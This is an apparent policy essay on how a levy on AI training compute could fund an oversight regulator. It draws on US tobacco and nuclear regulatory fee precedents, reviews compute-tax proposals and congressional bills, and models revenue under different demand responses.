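The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges tobacco companies for the cost of regulating them. Congress fixes the total, which was $599 million in the 2016 fiscal year and has been $712 million since 2019. As FDA (2014) explains, the agency first divides this sum among classes of product, in proportion to the number of units sold in each class multiplied by the tax rate that applied in 2003. It then divides each class's share among companies in proportion to the federal excise tax they pay.

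FDA's *FY 2016 Tobacco User Fee Yearly Allocation Formulation by Product Class* gives cigarettes a base of $5.12 billion in estimated taxes. Ten years later, FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* gives $3.22 billion, 37 per cent less. At the 2003 rate of 39 cents a pack, sales fell from about 13.1 billion packs to 8.2 billion. Cigarette makers' total fees barely changed, from roughly $590 million to $598 million, so the fee per pack rose from about 4.5 to 7.2 cents. The companies that still sell cigarettes, and probably their customers, paid the increase. But 7 cents is less than 1 per cent of the price of a pack, which is too little to set off the spiral in the worked example.

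The formula can increase a company's share of the bill even when its own sales fall. The base for cigars shrank by 19 per cent over the same ten years, but its share of the total base rose from 10.9 to 13.6 per cent because the base for cigarettes shrank faster.

A fixed total protects the agency's revenue from falling sales, but it doesn't adjust for inflation or new work. Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so $712 million buys about a fifth less than it did then. E-cigarettes have added a great deal to the agency's work, but FDA's *Tobacco User Fees* does not list them among the six classes that pay the fee. The law also bars FDA from charging any company more than its percentage share, so if one company fails to pay, the agency can't bill the others for its share.

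### Nuclear regulatory fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American reactors. By law it must recover about 100 per cent of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress pays for. It first bills companies for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and then divides what remains among licence holders as an annual fee. For operating reactors, the fee is

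annual fee = (budget for reactors − service fees) ÷ number of reactors.

The table, in millions of dollars, comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for reactors | 668.9 | 682.4 |
| Service fees | 174.1 | 158.6 |
| Total annual fees, after small adjustments | 500.0 | 527.6 |
| Number of reactors | 94 | 95 |
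| Annual fee per reactor | 5.32 | 5.55 |

The fall in service fees caused more than half of the rise in total annual fees. The commission had finished one large review and become quicker at renewing licences, so it billed applicants for less work and recovered more of its costs through annual fees on existing reactors.

The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, began paying the fee again in 2026. Without it, each of the other 94 reactors would have paid about $59,000 more. Closures raise the fee for the reactors that remain. The American fleet shrank from 104 reactors in 2012 to 92 in 2022, before new ones opened in Georgia. Dividing the 2026 bill among 92 reactors instead of 104 would raise the fee by 13 per cent, from about $5.1 million to $5.7 million. A large reactor sells a few hundred million dollars' worth of electricity a year, so such an increase would seldom close a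 plant by itself, though it could matter to one that was already losing money.

A 2019 law limits the annual fee for a reactor to its 2015 level plus inflation. Once the fee reaches that cap, the remaining reactors no longer cover the fees lost to further closures, so either Congress makes up the difference or the commission spends less. In 2026 the commission also capped some of its service fees, following an executive order. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports advanced reactors, objected that no statute provides a way to fund these caps. The objection seems fair, because a cap doesn't reduce the cost of a review. Under the usual formula, other licence holders would pay the excess through their annual fees unless Congress covered it.

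The commission's hourly rate for services also shows how hard it is to shrink a regulator in proportion to its work. Between 2025 and 2026, resignations and other changes reduced the staff hours used to calculate the rate by 9 per cent, but the costs fell by only 3 per cent because overheads hardly changed. The rate therefore rose from $318 to $337 an hour.

### Whether the money softened policy

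A government that depends on revenue from a harmful activity has a reason to protect it, and Faivre and Cen count political capture among the risks of taxing AI. The clearest American example I know of is from 2003, when an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal, and it warned that this might prevent it from making its next settlement payment to the states. Dozens of states had sued the company in the 1990s, but they now needed its money, so their attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did.

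The settlement also gave states a reason to protect the original companies from competition, since payments could fall when outsiders gained market share. New York and other states passed laws requiring outside companies to put comparable sums into escrow. These laws helped the original companies, but they probably also reduced smoking by making the cheapest cigarettes more expensive. They are therefore stronger evidence that states protected the companies paying them than that states protected smoking.

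The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children* reports that in the 2026 fiscal year states will spend only 3.4 per cent of their $21.7 billion in tobacco revenue on preventing smoking and helping people quit. The campaign wants that spending to rise. The figure is only weak evidence that states soften their policy on smoking to protect the revenue. A state may spend little on prevention because it would rather spend the money on schools, without wanting anyone to smoke.

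In California, by contrast, voters raised the cigarette tax and upheld the flavour ban, though both reduced First 5's income from Proposition 10. First 5 California describes its falling revenue as the result of a public health success, and First 5 Humboldt, writing in the Lost Coast Outpost, also credits the tax that funds it with reducing smoking. But these agencies do not set tobacco policy, so their attitude is a poor guide to what a legislature would do if its own budget depended on the tax.

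On this evidence, states have sometimes protected the companies that pay them, but it is much less clear that they have tolerated more smoking for revenue. Comparing states that sold most of their settlement payments with states that kept them would be more informative, because a state that has already sold its payments loses less when people quit. The FDA itself largely avoids the problem because its formula lets it collect the same $712 million whether Americans smoke eight billion packs a year or four billion.

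## Proposals for a levy on AI compute, and the aims given to them

People who want to tax AI compute have mostly decided what to tax and why, but not how much to charge. Some want to fund oversight of AI developers. Others want to slow the development of frontier models, or to raise general revenue in case AI reduces what governments collect from taxes on wages. Most say little about what would happen to the levy's revenue if developers changed their behavior in response.

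### Paying for oversight

Faivre and Cen begin with how little funding American AI oversight receives. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government. The institute requested $73 million for 2027. This funding depends on each year's political priorities, and Faivre and Cen think a levy on the industry would be more dependable.

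Faivre and Cen suggest that a levy to fund oversight could fall on the activity that creates the need for it, such as frontier training. The same levy could also serve as a corrective tax, since firms can reduce the compute they use for training, but Faivre and Cen do not discuss what the regulator would do if developers then trained less. They do observe that the case for correction is stronger when the tax base is close to the harm, and the case for funding or redistribution when it is close to profits or sales. By that standard, training compute is a good base for a corrective levy but a poor one for funding an agency.

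The proposals use the FDA's tobacco fee as their precedent for making an industry pay for its own regulator. But Congress sets the total amount that fee raises, whereas revenue from a charge on each hour of computing would vary with use, more like revenue from California's tax on each pack of cigarettes.

Faivre and Cen compare several ways to tax computing. A charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, reaches people who use AI but misses most of the training that produces the models. A sales tax on computing bought from data centres reaches training too, but a developer can avoid it by building its own data centre. To prevent this, the tax has to cover internal use, which has no sale price, so the government would need to charge a fixed sum per unit of computing. An excise on data centres' electricity and water reaches all their computing, including much that is unrelated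 to AI. For a levy on frontier training, the fixed charge that includes internal use looks the most suitable, although officials would still have to separate frontier training from other computing.

A tax also has a procedural advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass one by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate. But reconciliation is for fiscal measures, so Congress could use it to create the levy and still fail to give any agency the power to inspect developers.

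### Slowing frontier development

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) gives the most detailed plan for slowing AI with a tax. The plan would limit each company's R&D compute, which includes everything from small experiments to final training runs. A hard cap would set the most a company could use in a year, and a company that passed a lower threshold would pay a tax whose rate rose with its use. A separate cap on individual training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model. Calero gives no figures for the caps, the threshold or the tax.

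The tax covers R&D compute because final training runs make up only about a tenth of it, according to an estimate for one company in one year. Most improvements in algorithms come from the other nine-tenths, so a tax on final runs alone would largely miss them. R&D compute is harder to check than final runs alone. An auditor could subtract the compute used to serve customers from a company's total, but the company might report research compute as serving customers. A company could also split itself into several firms, each below the threshold.

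Calero wants caps for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as an AI system that its developer cannot control, and taxes for harms that grow gradually. This is close to Weitzman's argument about limits and taxes. Calero treats revenue as a welcome by-product, and expects that as companies become willing to pay more for computing, the tax will raise more money but do less to slow them down, as happens with tobacco duty where incomes are rising.

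Revenue from a tax that rises steeply just below a cap would be erratic. Suppose the cap is 100 units of computing, the tax starts at 60, and the rate goes up by 1 with each further unit. A company at the cap pays about 800 (40² ÷ 2). If it cuts back to 80 units, it pays about 200, so reducing its computing by one-fifth cuts its bill by three-quarters. Revenue would be steady only if companies wanted more than 100 units and the cap held them there, but then the cap would be limiting their computing rather than the tax.

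Timing is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to fund an agency this way. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable and wants governments to hold the tax in reserve until there is evidence of serious danger. Officials need staff and test results to find that evidence. Calero agrees that they should build this capacity in advance, so the money for it has to come from a source other than the tax.

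Calero proposes a different tax to address unemployment. It would apply to the use of AI systems, with a higher rate for more capable ones, on the assumption that these are more likely to replace workers than to help them. The rate could not be set too high, because businesses would then switch to open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves.

Permits are the main alternative to a tax. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes capping the total computing that developers may use for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could trade. A developer whose safeguards did well in independent evaluations would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

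This discount could undermine the cap. If 100 permits cover 100 units of computing and every developer then earns a discount of half, the same permits cover 200 units. The regulator would have to cut the number of permits to 50 to keep computing at 100. Each permit would then be worth twice as much, because it allows twice as much computing, and the auction would raise the same sum as before. The regulator can therefore reward safety without losing revenue if it adjusts the number of permits. A much tighter cap on computing could still reduce revenue, if the higher permit price didn't make up for the smaller number sold.

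Christoph would spend the auction money on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, which comes close to an international fund for AI oversight. The article gives no cap, price or budget, and does not explain who would collect the money and send it abroad. It also cites the fall in emissions under the EU's carbon market as a sign of what permits can do, although the carbon price probably caused less than half of that fall.

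### Raising general revenue

American politicians who want to tax AI have mostly wanted to share its gains or compensate people it harms. Faivre and Cen list several proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Because companies would pay Sanders's tax only once, they could not shrink its base later, but the tax would also do nothing to discourage training.

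A more detailed proposal, in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), is a percentage surcharge on the tokens that AI companies sell. Companies with revenue above a threshold would pay it to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI developers of their own would also receive money. Sales to other businesses would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues use a rate of 10 per cent only to illustrate the arithmetic.

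They prefer this to a tax on the number of calculations a computer performs, partly because computing keeps getting more efficient. If a developer finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, a tax on calculations raises half as much, even though the AI replaces just as much human work. They say a token tax would still raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price. If competition forced the developer to pass its savings on to customers, the price and the tax would both fall.

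Their point about efficiency matters at least as much for oversight. A model trained with half the calculations may be just as dangerous and need as much testing. The levy would then raise less per model, while the cost of inspecting each model stayed the same. Total revenue might still not fall, because developers may use the savings to train larger models.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also favour taxing AI services that people buy for their own use, and argue against taxing compute now. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers.) They compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution, because it would discourage investment in something the rest of the economy needs to grow. A tax on chatbot subscriptions falls on consumption and leaves the developer's incentive to build data centres largely intact.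 Much later, if AI systems ran companies on their own and reinvested nearly everything they earned, governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulate.

This is persuasive as advice on general revenue, and most of the American studies in Goulder's survey support it. But Korinek and Lockwood do not consider whether frontier training harms third parties. If it does, a compute tax would discourage some investment that society would be better off without, and the comparison with steel is no longer enough to decide whether to tax compute.

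### Who sees the conflict

Gordon and Patel give the clearest statement of the conflict between slowing AI and raising money in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center in Washington. Senator Ron Wyden had just proposed a new excise tax to help communities and workers affected by data centres. Gordon and Patel reply that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They add that the base of a compute tax would shrink anyway as training became more efficient.

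They are right that the two aims conflict but overstate how early the conflict begins. Until the levy reaches the revenue-maximising rate, raising it both brings in more revenue and further reduces the activity. In the worked example, that rate cuts the activity in half.

The table compares the proposals that set out a base and an aim.

| Proposal | Base | Who pays | Rate | Main aim | Conflict between aims |
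|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faivre and Cen | Several options, including compute, tokens and electricity | Depends on the base | None given | Correction, redistribution and oversight | Match each aim to a suitable base, but do not discuss falling revenue |
| Calero | R&D compute above a threshold | Large developers | Rising, no figures | Slowing development | Avoided, since revenue is a by-product |
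| Christoph | Permits for high-stakes training runs | Developers | Auction price | Safer and limited training | Not discussed |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users | AI companies above a revenue threshold | 10% as an illustration | Replacing lost taxes | Want to avoid slowing innovation |
| Korinek and Lockwood | AI services for consumers | Buyers, through the price | None given | General revenue | Oppose compute taxes because they discourage investment |

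Calero's proposal and the two token-tax proposals largely avoid the conflict between changing behavior and raising revenue because each has one dominant aim. The conflict is most serious for Faivre and Cen and for Christoph, who want to change what developers do and also have plans for the money.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital in general. They cite a study in which AI reduces future American debt in every scenario, but even in the best one, federal debt is about 126 per cent of GDP in three decades, against a current projection of 175 per cent. No narrow tax on AI would make much difference to a debt of that size, which is a good argument against relying on a compute levy to repair the public finances. The argument has little bearing on a levy to fund an oversight agency, which might need a hundred million dollars a year rather than trillions.

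### The case against any compute tax

Some critics reject compute taxes altogether. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published in June 2026 by ITIF, a Washington research group that promotes innovation, gives four reasons. A tax would slow the productivity growth that AI could bring, which matters because official forecasters expect American productivity to rise by only 1.4 per cent a year until 2035. It would also drive investment abroad and do little to protect government revenue. Finally, the paper argues that AI is very unlikely to cause mass unemployment in the first place.

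The third reason seriously challenges the case for using the tax to raise general revenue. ITIF calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, because economic growth also adds to revenue. Nothing like that has happened in the past 73 years. The past may be a poor guide if AI spreads much faster than earlier machines, but anyone who bases the case for the tax on a collapse in wage taxes needs to explain why it would be so sudden. Neither this argument nor the one about unemployment applies to a levy meant to pay for testing or to slow frontier training.

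The first two reasons partly undercut each other. If developers can easily move their computing abroad and sell the results to American customers, the tax does little to slow the use of AI in the United States, but if they cannot move, it drives away less investment. The productivity argument also concerns a tax on all AI computing. ITIF's examples include drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which a levy on frontier training alone would affect only if developers passed the cost on.

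Relocation is the most damaging objection because it defeats every aim of the levy. If developers move abroad, the government loses the revenue, development continues elsewhere, and an oversight agency may lose access to the developers it was supposed to inspect. ITIF notes that AI firms are already looking for data centre sites abroad, with Brazil and Mexico attracting investment and the United Arab Emirates hoping to. They are looking because of opposition to new data centres in the United States, so their search does not show how they would respond to a tax. Calero accepts that a slowdown needs either an international agreement or an American lead over China large enough for the United States to act alone.

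### How Congress might pay for a regulator

Congress has considered funding AI oversight through ordinary appropriations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to ArcaMax, it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times the most the centre could receive in 2026. CAISI could also have kept the fees it charged for licensing private auditors. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that the money was for setting standards and running the programme under which those auditors would check developers. Congress would still have had to vote the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

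Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, proposing a new office in the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for authorising no money for the office and giving it hardly any power to charge fees. The bill covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office. It used compute to determine who had to comply, rather than to charge developers for each operation. Trahan has since revised the bill.

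By 4 December 2026, Congress had two further serious proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The comparison covers the regulator's powers but not its budget. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the release announcing the outline of the SAFE AI Act, promises strong government oversight but does not mention how to pay for it. The text of a bill may still include a funding clause, but its sponsors did not make funding part of their public case.

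The bills differ in how much work they would leave to the government. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations to evaluate models, which could keep part of the cost off the public budget if developers paid for the evaluations. A White House body called the SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so its regulator would probably need more staff and a larger budget.

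The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require developers to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs they use to develop them, which could include compute. A regulator with that power could slow frontier training directly, without waiting for developers to respond to a tax. If Congress also funded the regulator from general taxation, its budget would not shrink automatically when developers trained less. Congress could still cut it for other reasons, which is the risk that Faivre and Cen hope a levy would remove.

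## How much a levy on frontier training could raise

No government has charged developers for training a frontier model, so any revenue figure is an estimate, and some of the inputs are weak. On the figures below, a rate of about 6 per cent on final training runs would pay for an agency with the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it would hardly slow training. At rates high enough to slow training, the levy might raise billions of dollars or nothing, depending on how developers respond.

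### The size of the base

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has had to disclose its costs because it sold shares to the public in November. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Of that, $5.6 billion was for the second quarter, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the third-quarter cost at nearly $10 billion. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the fourth quarter will cost about $14 billion and the whole year about $33 billion.

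Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI sit inside larger companies, which makes their spending harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used computing power equivalent to 2.9 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of 6.1 million for all five laboratories. If the other three pay as much per chip as OpenAI and Anthropic and have grown as fast, the five will spend about $170 billion in 2026. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic has grown unusually fast and Google designs many of its own chips.

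OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. If the same split applies to all five developers, their R&D compute comes to about $85 billion. If final training runs make up a tenth of that, they cost about $8.5 billion.

The one-tenth figure is the weakest of these assumptions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. But the last two are Chinese developers that together spent about $360 million on R&D compute in a year, against OpenAI's $5 billion, so the evidence for the largest developers comes from one laboratory in one year. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share from reports of the company's total bill and its own calculations of what each released model cost to train. If the share were as high as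 MiniMax's, the base would be $19 billion.

A charge per operation would probably draw more of its revenue from final runs than a charge per chip-hour would. Final runs keep chips busy, while experiments leave them idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply of AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's $50 billion buys one-eighth of the supply in 2026, and everyone else pays similar prices, the world will spend about $400 billion on AI compute this year. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) puts four technology companies' planned spending on data centres at more than $740 billion for the year. That money buys buildings and chips that will last for several years. Developers rent many of the same chips, so adding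 the two figures would count those chips twice.

| Base | Estimate for 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, five developers | $8.5 billion | One-tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024 |
| All R&D compute, five developers | $85 billion | Half of their total compute, as at OpenAI in 2025 |
| All AI compute worldwide | $400 billion | OpenAI uses one-eighth, and others pay similar prices |

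The five developers are American or belong to American companies, so one government could in principle tax them all, but no single government could tax the whole $400 billion.

### What an oversight budget would take

Existing AI oversight bodies have small budgets. CAISI, the American centre that tests advanced models, could receive at most $10 million in 2026. The European Union's AI Office started in 2024 with about €47 million, and Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million and spends more than a third of it checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

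The table shows the levy, as a percentage of compute cost, that would cover each budget if developers did not change their behaviour. The dollar figures are approximate conversions.

| Yearly budget | Final runs | R&D compute | All AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI) | 0.12% | 0.012% | 0.003% |
| $50 million (EU AI Office) | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.013% |
| $90 million (UK institute) | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.023% |
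| $500 million (IAEA) | 5.9% | 0.59% | 0.13% |
| $680 million (US reactor regulation) | 8.0% | 0.80% | 0.17% |

Developers could afford any of these. Anthropic had about 19 per cent of the five developers' compute, so its share of a $500 million budget would be about $95 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter alone, which Forlini reports as $11.6 billion.

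A government might prefer to charge a fixed sum per operation. Denain and Wu convert the size of a training run into money with the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The chip in their calculation, Nvidia's H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Take a utilisation of 25 per cent and a price of $2 an hour, both near the middle of their ranges. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the original FRONTIER Act would have applied, then costs about $225 million. The $8.5 billion base would pay for about 38 such runs, and a $500 million budget would add about $13 million to the cost of each. The ends of their ranges put the cost of the run anywhere between about $120 million and $560 million. A fixed charge per operation would also become a larger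 percentage of the cost as chips improved.

At these rates, the levy would do very little to curb training. If the elasticity is 2, a levy of 1.1 per cent cuts training by about 2 per cent. If demand triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending has, growth makes up that loss in about a week. Raising $500 million would take a rate of 6.7 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent if developers didn't respond to the levy. The higher rate would cut training by 12 per cent, or about six weeks' growth.

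### A rate high enough to slow training

There appears to be no published estimate of how spending on frontier training responds to its price. Calero lists the elasticity of demand for hardware among the questions on which it is hard to be confident. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary short-run elasticities for tokens of slightly above 1. These are a poor guide to training, because a business buying tokens can switch between models from one day to the next, while a developer decides on a large training run perhaps once or twice a year.

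Chips are also scarce now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes modelling in which the supply of tokens grows threefold to fourfold a year and demand grows about tenfold. In such a shortage, a tax on all AI compute would probably not shrink its base much, because other buyers would take any chips that one gave up. The shortage would not protect the base of a levy on training alone, because developers could use the same chips to serve customers instead.

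Economic theory gives a rough idea of the response to expect. Let *C* be what a developer spends on compute for a run before tax, *V*(*C*) what the finished model is worth to the developer, and *r* the levy as a fraction of the cost. The developer chooses *C* to make

*V*(*C*) − (1 + *r*) × *C*

as large as possible. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the model's value, the best *C* is proportional to 1/(1 + *r*), and the elasticity is 1. The developer then spends the same total at any rate, and the levy only changes how much of it goes on compute. If the value rises with the square root of compute, the best *C* is proportional to 1/(1 + *r*)², and the elasticity is 2. Both value functions are guesses, but the calculation shows that an elasticity of 2 is a reasonable starting point.

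The next table applies three kinds of response to the $8.5 billion base. In the first, the elasticity is 2 at every price. In the second, a small levy has nearly the same effect as in the first, but demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a rate of 50 per cent. In the third, each of the five developers either spends $1.7 billion on final runs or stops. One stops when the rate passes 40 per cent, and the others when it passes 80, 120, 160 and 200 per cent. These thresholds are only illustrative. All amounts are in billions of dollars, and the base is the cost of compute before the levy.

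| Levy | Constant elasticity: base | Revenue | Straight line: base | Revenue | Train or stop: base | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 200% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 900% | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With constant elasticity, a levy of 900 per cent cuts frontier training by 99 per cent and still raises about $770 million, more than enough to fund an agency the size of the IAEA. This is hard to believe, because developers would have to keep paying ten dollars for every dollar's worth of compute. Jackson and Saba's objection to constant elasticity is stronger for frontier training than for cigarettes, because a model trained on a hundredth of its rivals' compute would probably not be a frontier model, and a developer might see no point in training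 it.

The other two responses are more plausible at high rates. If developers either train or stop, one still pays $3.4 billion at a rate of 200 per cent, but none pays anything at 201 per cent. Officials could not predict such a drop from past receipts, because receipts do not show how close a developer is to stopping.

To cut final training runs by 90 per cent, a government would need a levy of about 216 per cent if demand has constant elasticity, and would collect $1.8 billion. If demand is linear, it would need a levy of only 45 per cent and would collect about $380 million, enough to fund several bodies the size of Britain's AI institute but not one the size of the IAEA. Whether a levy that nearly ends frontier training could still pay for a large inspectorate therefore depends on the shape of demand, which is unknown.

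A levy on all R&D compute would raise ten times as much in each case, provided that demand had the same shape. With a straight-line demand curve, it would raise $3.8 billion after a cut of nine-tenths. But demand for all R&D compute may well respond differently, because only a levy limited to final runs gives developers a reason to do more experiments instead, or to describe part of a final run as an experiment.

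### Growth, a few payers and gaps between runs

If demand grows rapidly, a high levy could be more effective at raising money than at limiting training. If a rate of 216 per cent cuts final runs by nine-tenths and demand triples every year, training returns to its original level in just over two years. Over the same period, annual revenue rises from $1.8 billion to about $18 billion. The government would have to keep raising the rate to hold training down.

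Signed contracts suggest more growth. Anthropic expects about $448 billion of its spending commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. That is about $105 billion a year, more than two and a half times its rate of spending in the third quarter, although not all of it is for compute. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the growth. But customers must eventually provide the money, and Anthropic warns in its filing that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract.

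Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, though the company can leave some of them if a supplier fails to deliver. Such contracts make the base of a broad compute levy fairly secure for several years. They do much less to secure the base of a levy on training, because they commit the company to paying for chips but not to using them for training.

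A levy on frontier training would also depend on very few payers. The table shows each developer's share of the five developers' total compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimates, and what each would pay if they split a $500 million bill in proportion to those shares.

| Developer | Share of compute | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | $142 million |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | $129 million |
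| Anthropic | 19% | $97 million |
| Meta | 16% | $81 million |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | $50 million |

These shares are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose compute could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Whatever the exact shares, one company's decision could remove a quarter of the revenue. Even fewer companies may end up paying the levy. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel predicts that two companies will come to control most of the supply because they can outbid everyone else.

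Large training runs also come at irregular intervals. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI expected its R&D compute spending to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A levy on final runs can therefore raise less in a year when the developer spends far more on research.

Suppose the five developers between them start an average of five large runs a year, all of the same size and each at a random time. In about one year in eight, they would start two or fewer, and the agency would receive at most 40 per cent of its usual income. Real developers watch one another and may well start their runs at about the same time, which would make the swings in income larger. Spreading the charge over the months of each run would smooth the income a little, but the levy would still raise nothing in a year when nobody trained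 a large model.

### Efficiency and relocation

Developers can reduce their bill by training the same model with less compute or by training it in another country. To the treasury the two look alike. Let *g* be the factor by which demand for training compute would otherwise grow each year, and λ the fraction of the base that efficiency and relocation together remove. Next year's base is then

*B* × *g* × (1 − λ),

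and it shrinks whenever *g* × (1 − λ) is below 1. If demand triples, the base still grows unless λ is above two-thirds. If demand is flat, any loss shrinks it.

The table shows the rate on final runs that would raise $500 million after three years, assuming no further response to the levy. No one knows the value of λ, so the losses of 30 and 50 per cent are examples.

| Growth in demand each year | No loss | 30% lost each year | 50% lost each year |
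|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 17% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 1.7% | 5.1% | 14% |
| 3 times | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The bottom row is an extreme case, because three years of tripling would take spending on final runs to about $230 billion a year and the five developers' total compute bill to more than $4 trillion. The top row is the more useful warning. If demand stopped growing and half the tax base disappeared each year, a modest levy would have to become severe within three years to fund the same agency.

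The levy could itself increase λ. Epoch AI argues, with examples from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that a shortage of compute pushes smaller laboratories to try risky ideas that might save a great deal of it. A high price might have the same effect on large laboratories. Faivre and Cen count more efficient training among the benefits of taxing data centres because it saves electricity and water, but it also reduces an oversight agency's income. Relocation is worse for the agency, because it may also lose access to the developer.

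### If training stops

If frontier training stopped altogether, because the levy had become prohibitive or governments had agreed to ban such training, a levy on final runs would raise nothing, whatever its rate. The agency would have fewer new models to test, but it would have to check that nobody was training one in secret. Data centres would still be serving customers, so inspectors would need to check what thousands of chips were doing. The IAEA does a similar job in countries without nuclear weapons, and its member states fund it through yearly contributions that do not depend on whether anyone builds weapons.

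The halt's effect on revenue depends on how broad the levy is and which activities stop. In the table, each levy starts at the rate that raises $500 million from its base, and the chips that developers used for training sit idle during the halt.

| Base | Rate | Revenue if final runs stop | Revenue if all R&D stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |
| R&D compute | 0.59% | $450 million | 0 |
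| All AI compute worldwide | 0.125% | $489 million | $394 million |

Developers would probably use the chips to run existing models while customers were short of tokens, so a levy on all AI compute might lose almost no revenue. A levy on R&D compute would still raise money under a ban on final runs, but not under a ban on research. If the agency relied on a levy on final runs alone and its costs stayed at $500 million a year, a three-year halt would leave it $1.5 billion short. To save that much over the five years before the halt, the government would have had to charge about 9.4 per cent instead of 5.9.

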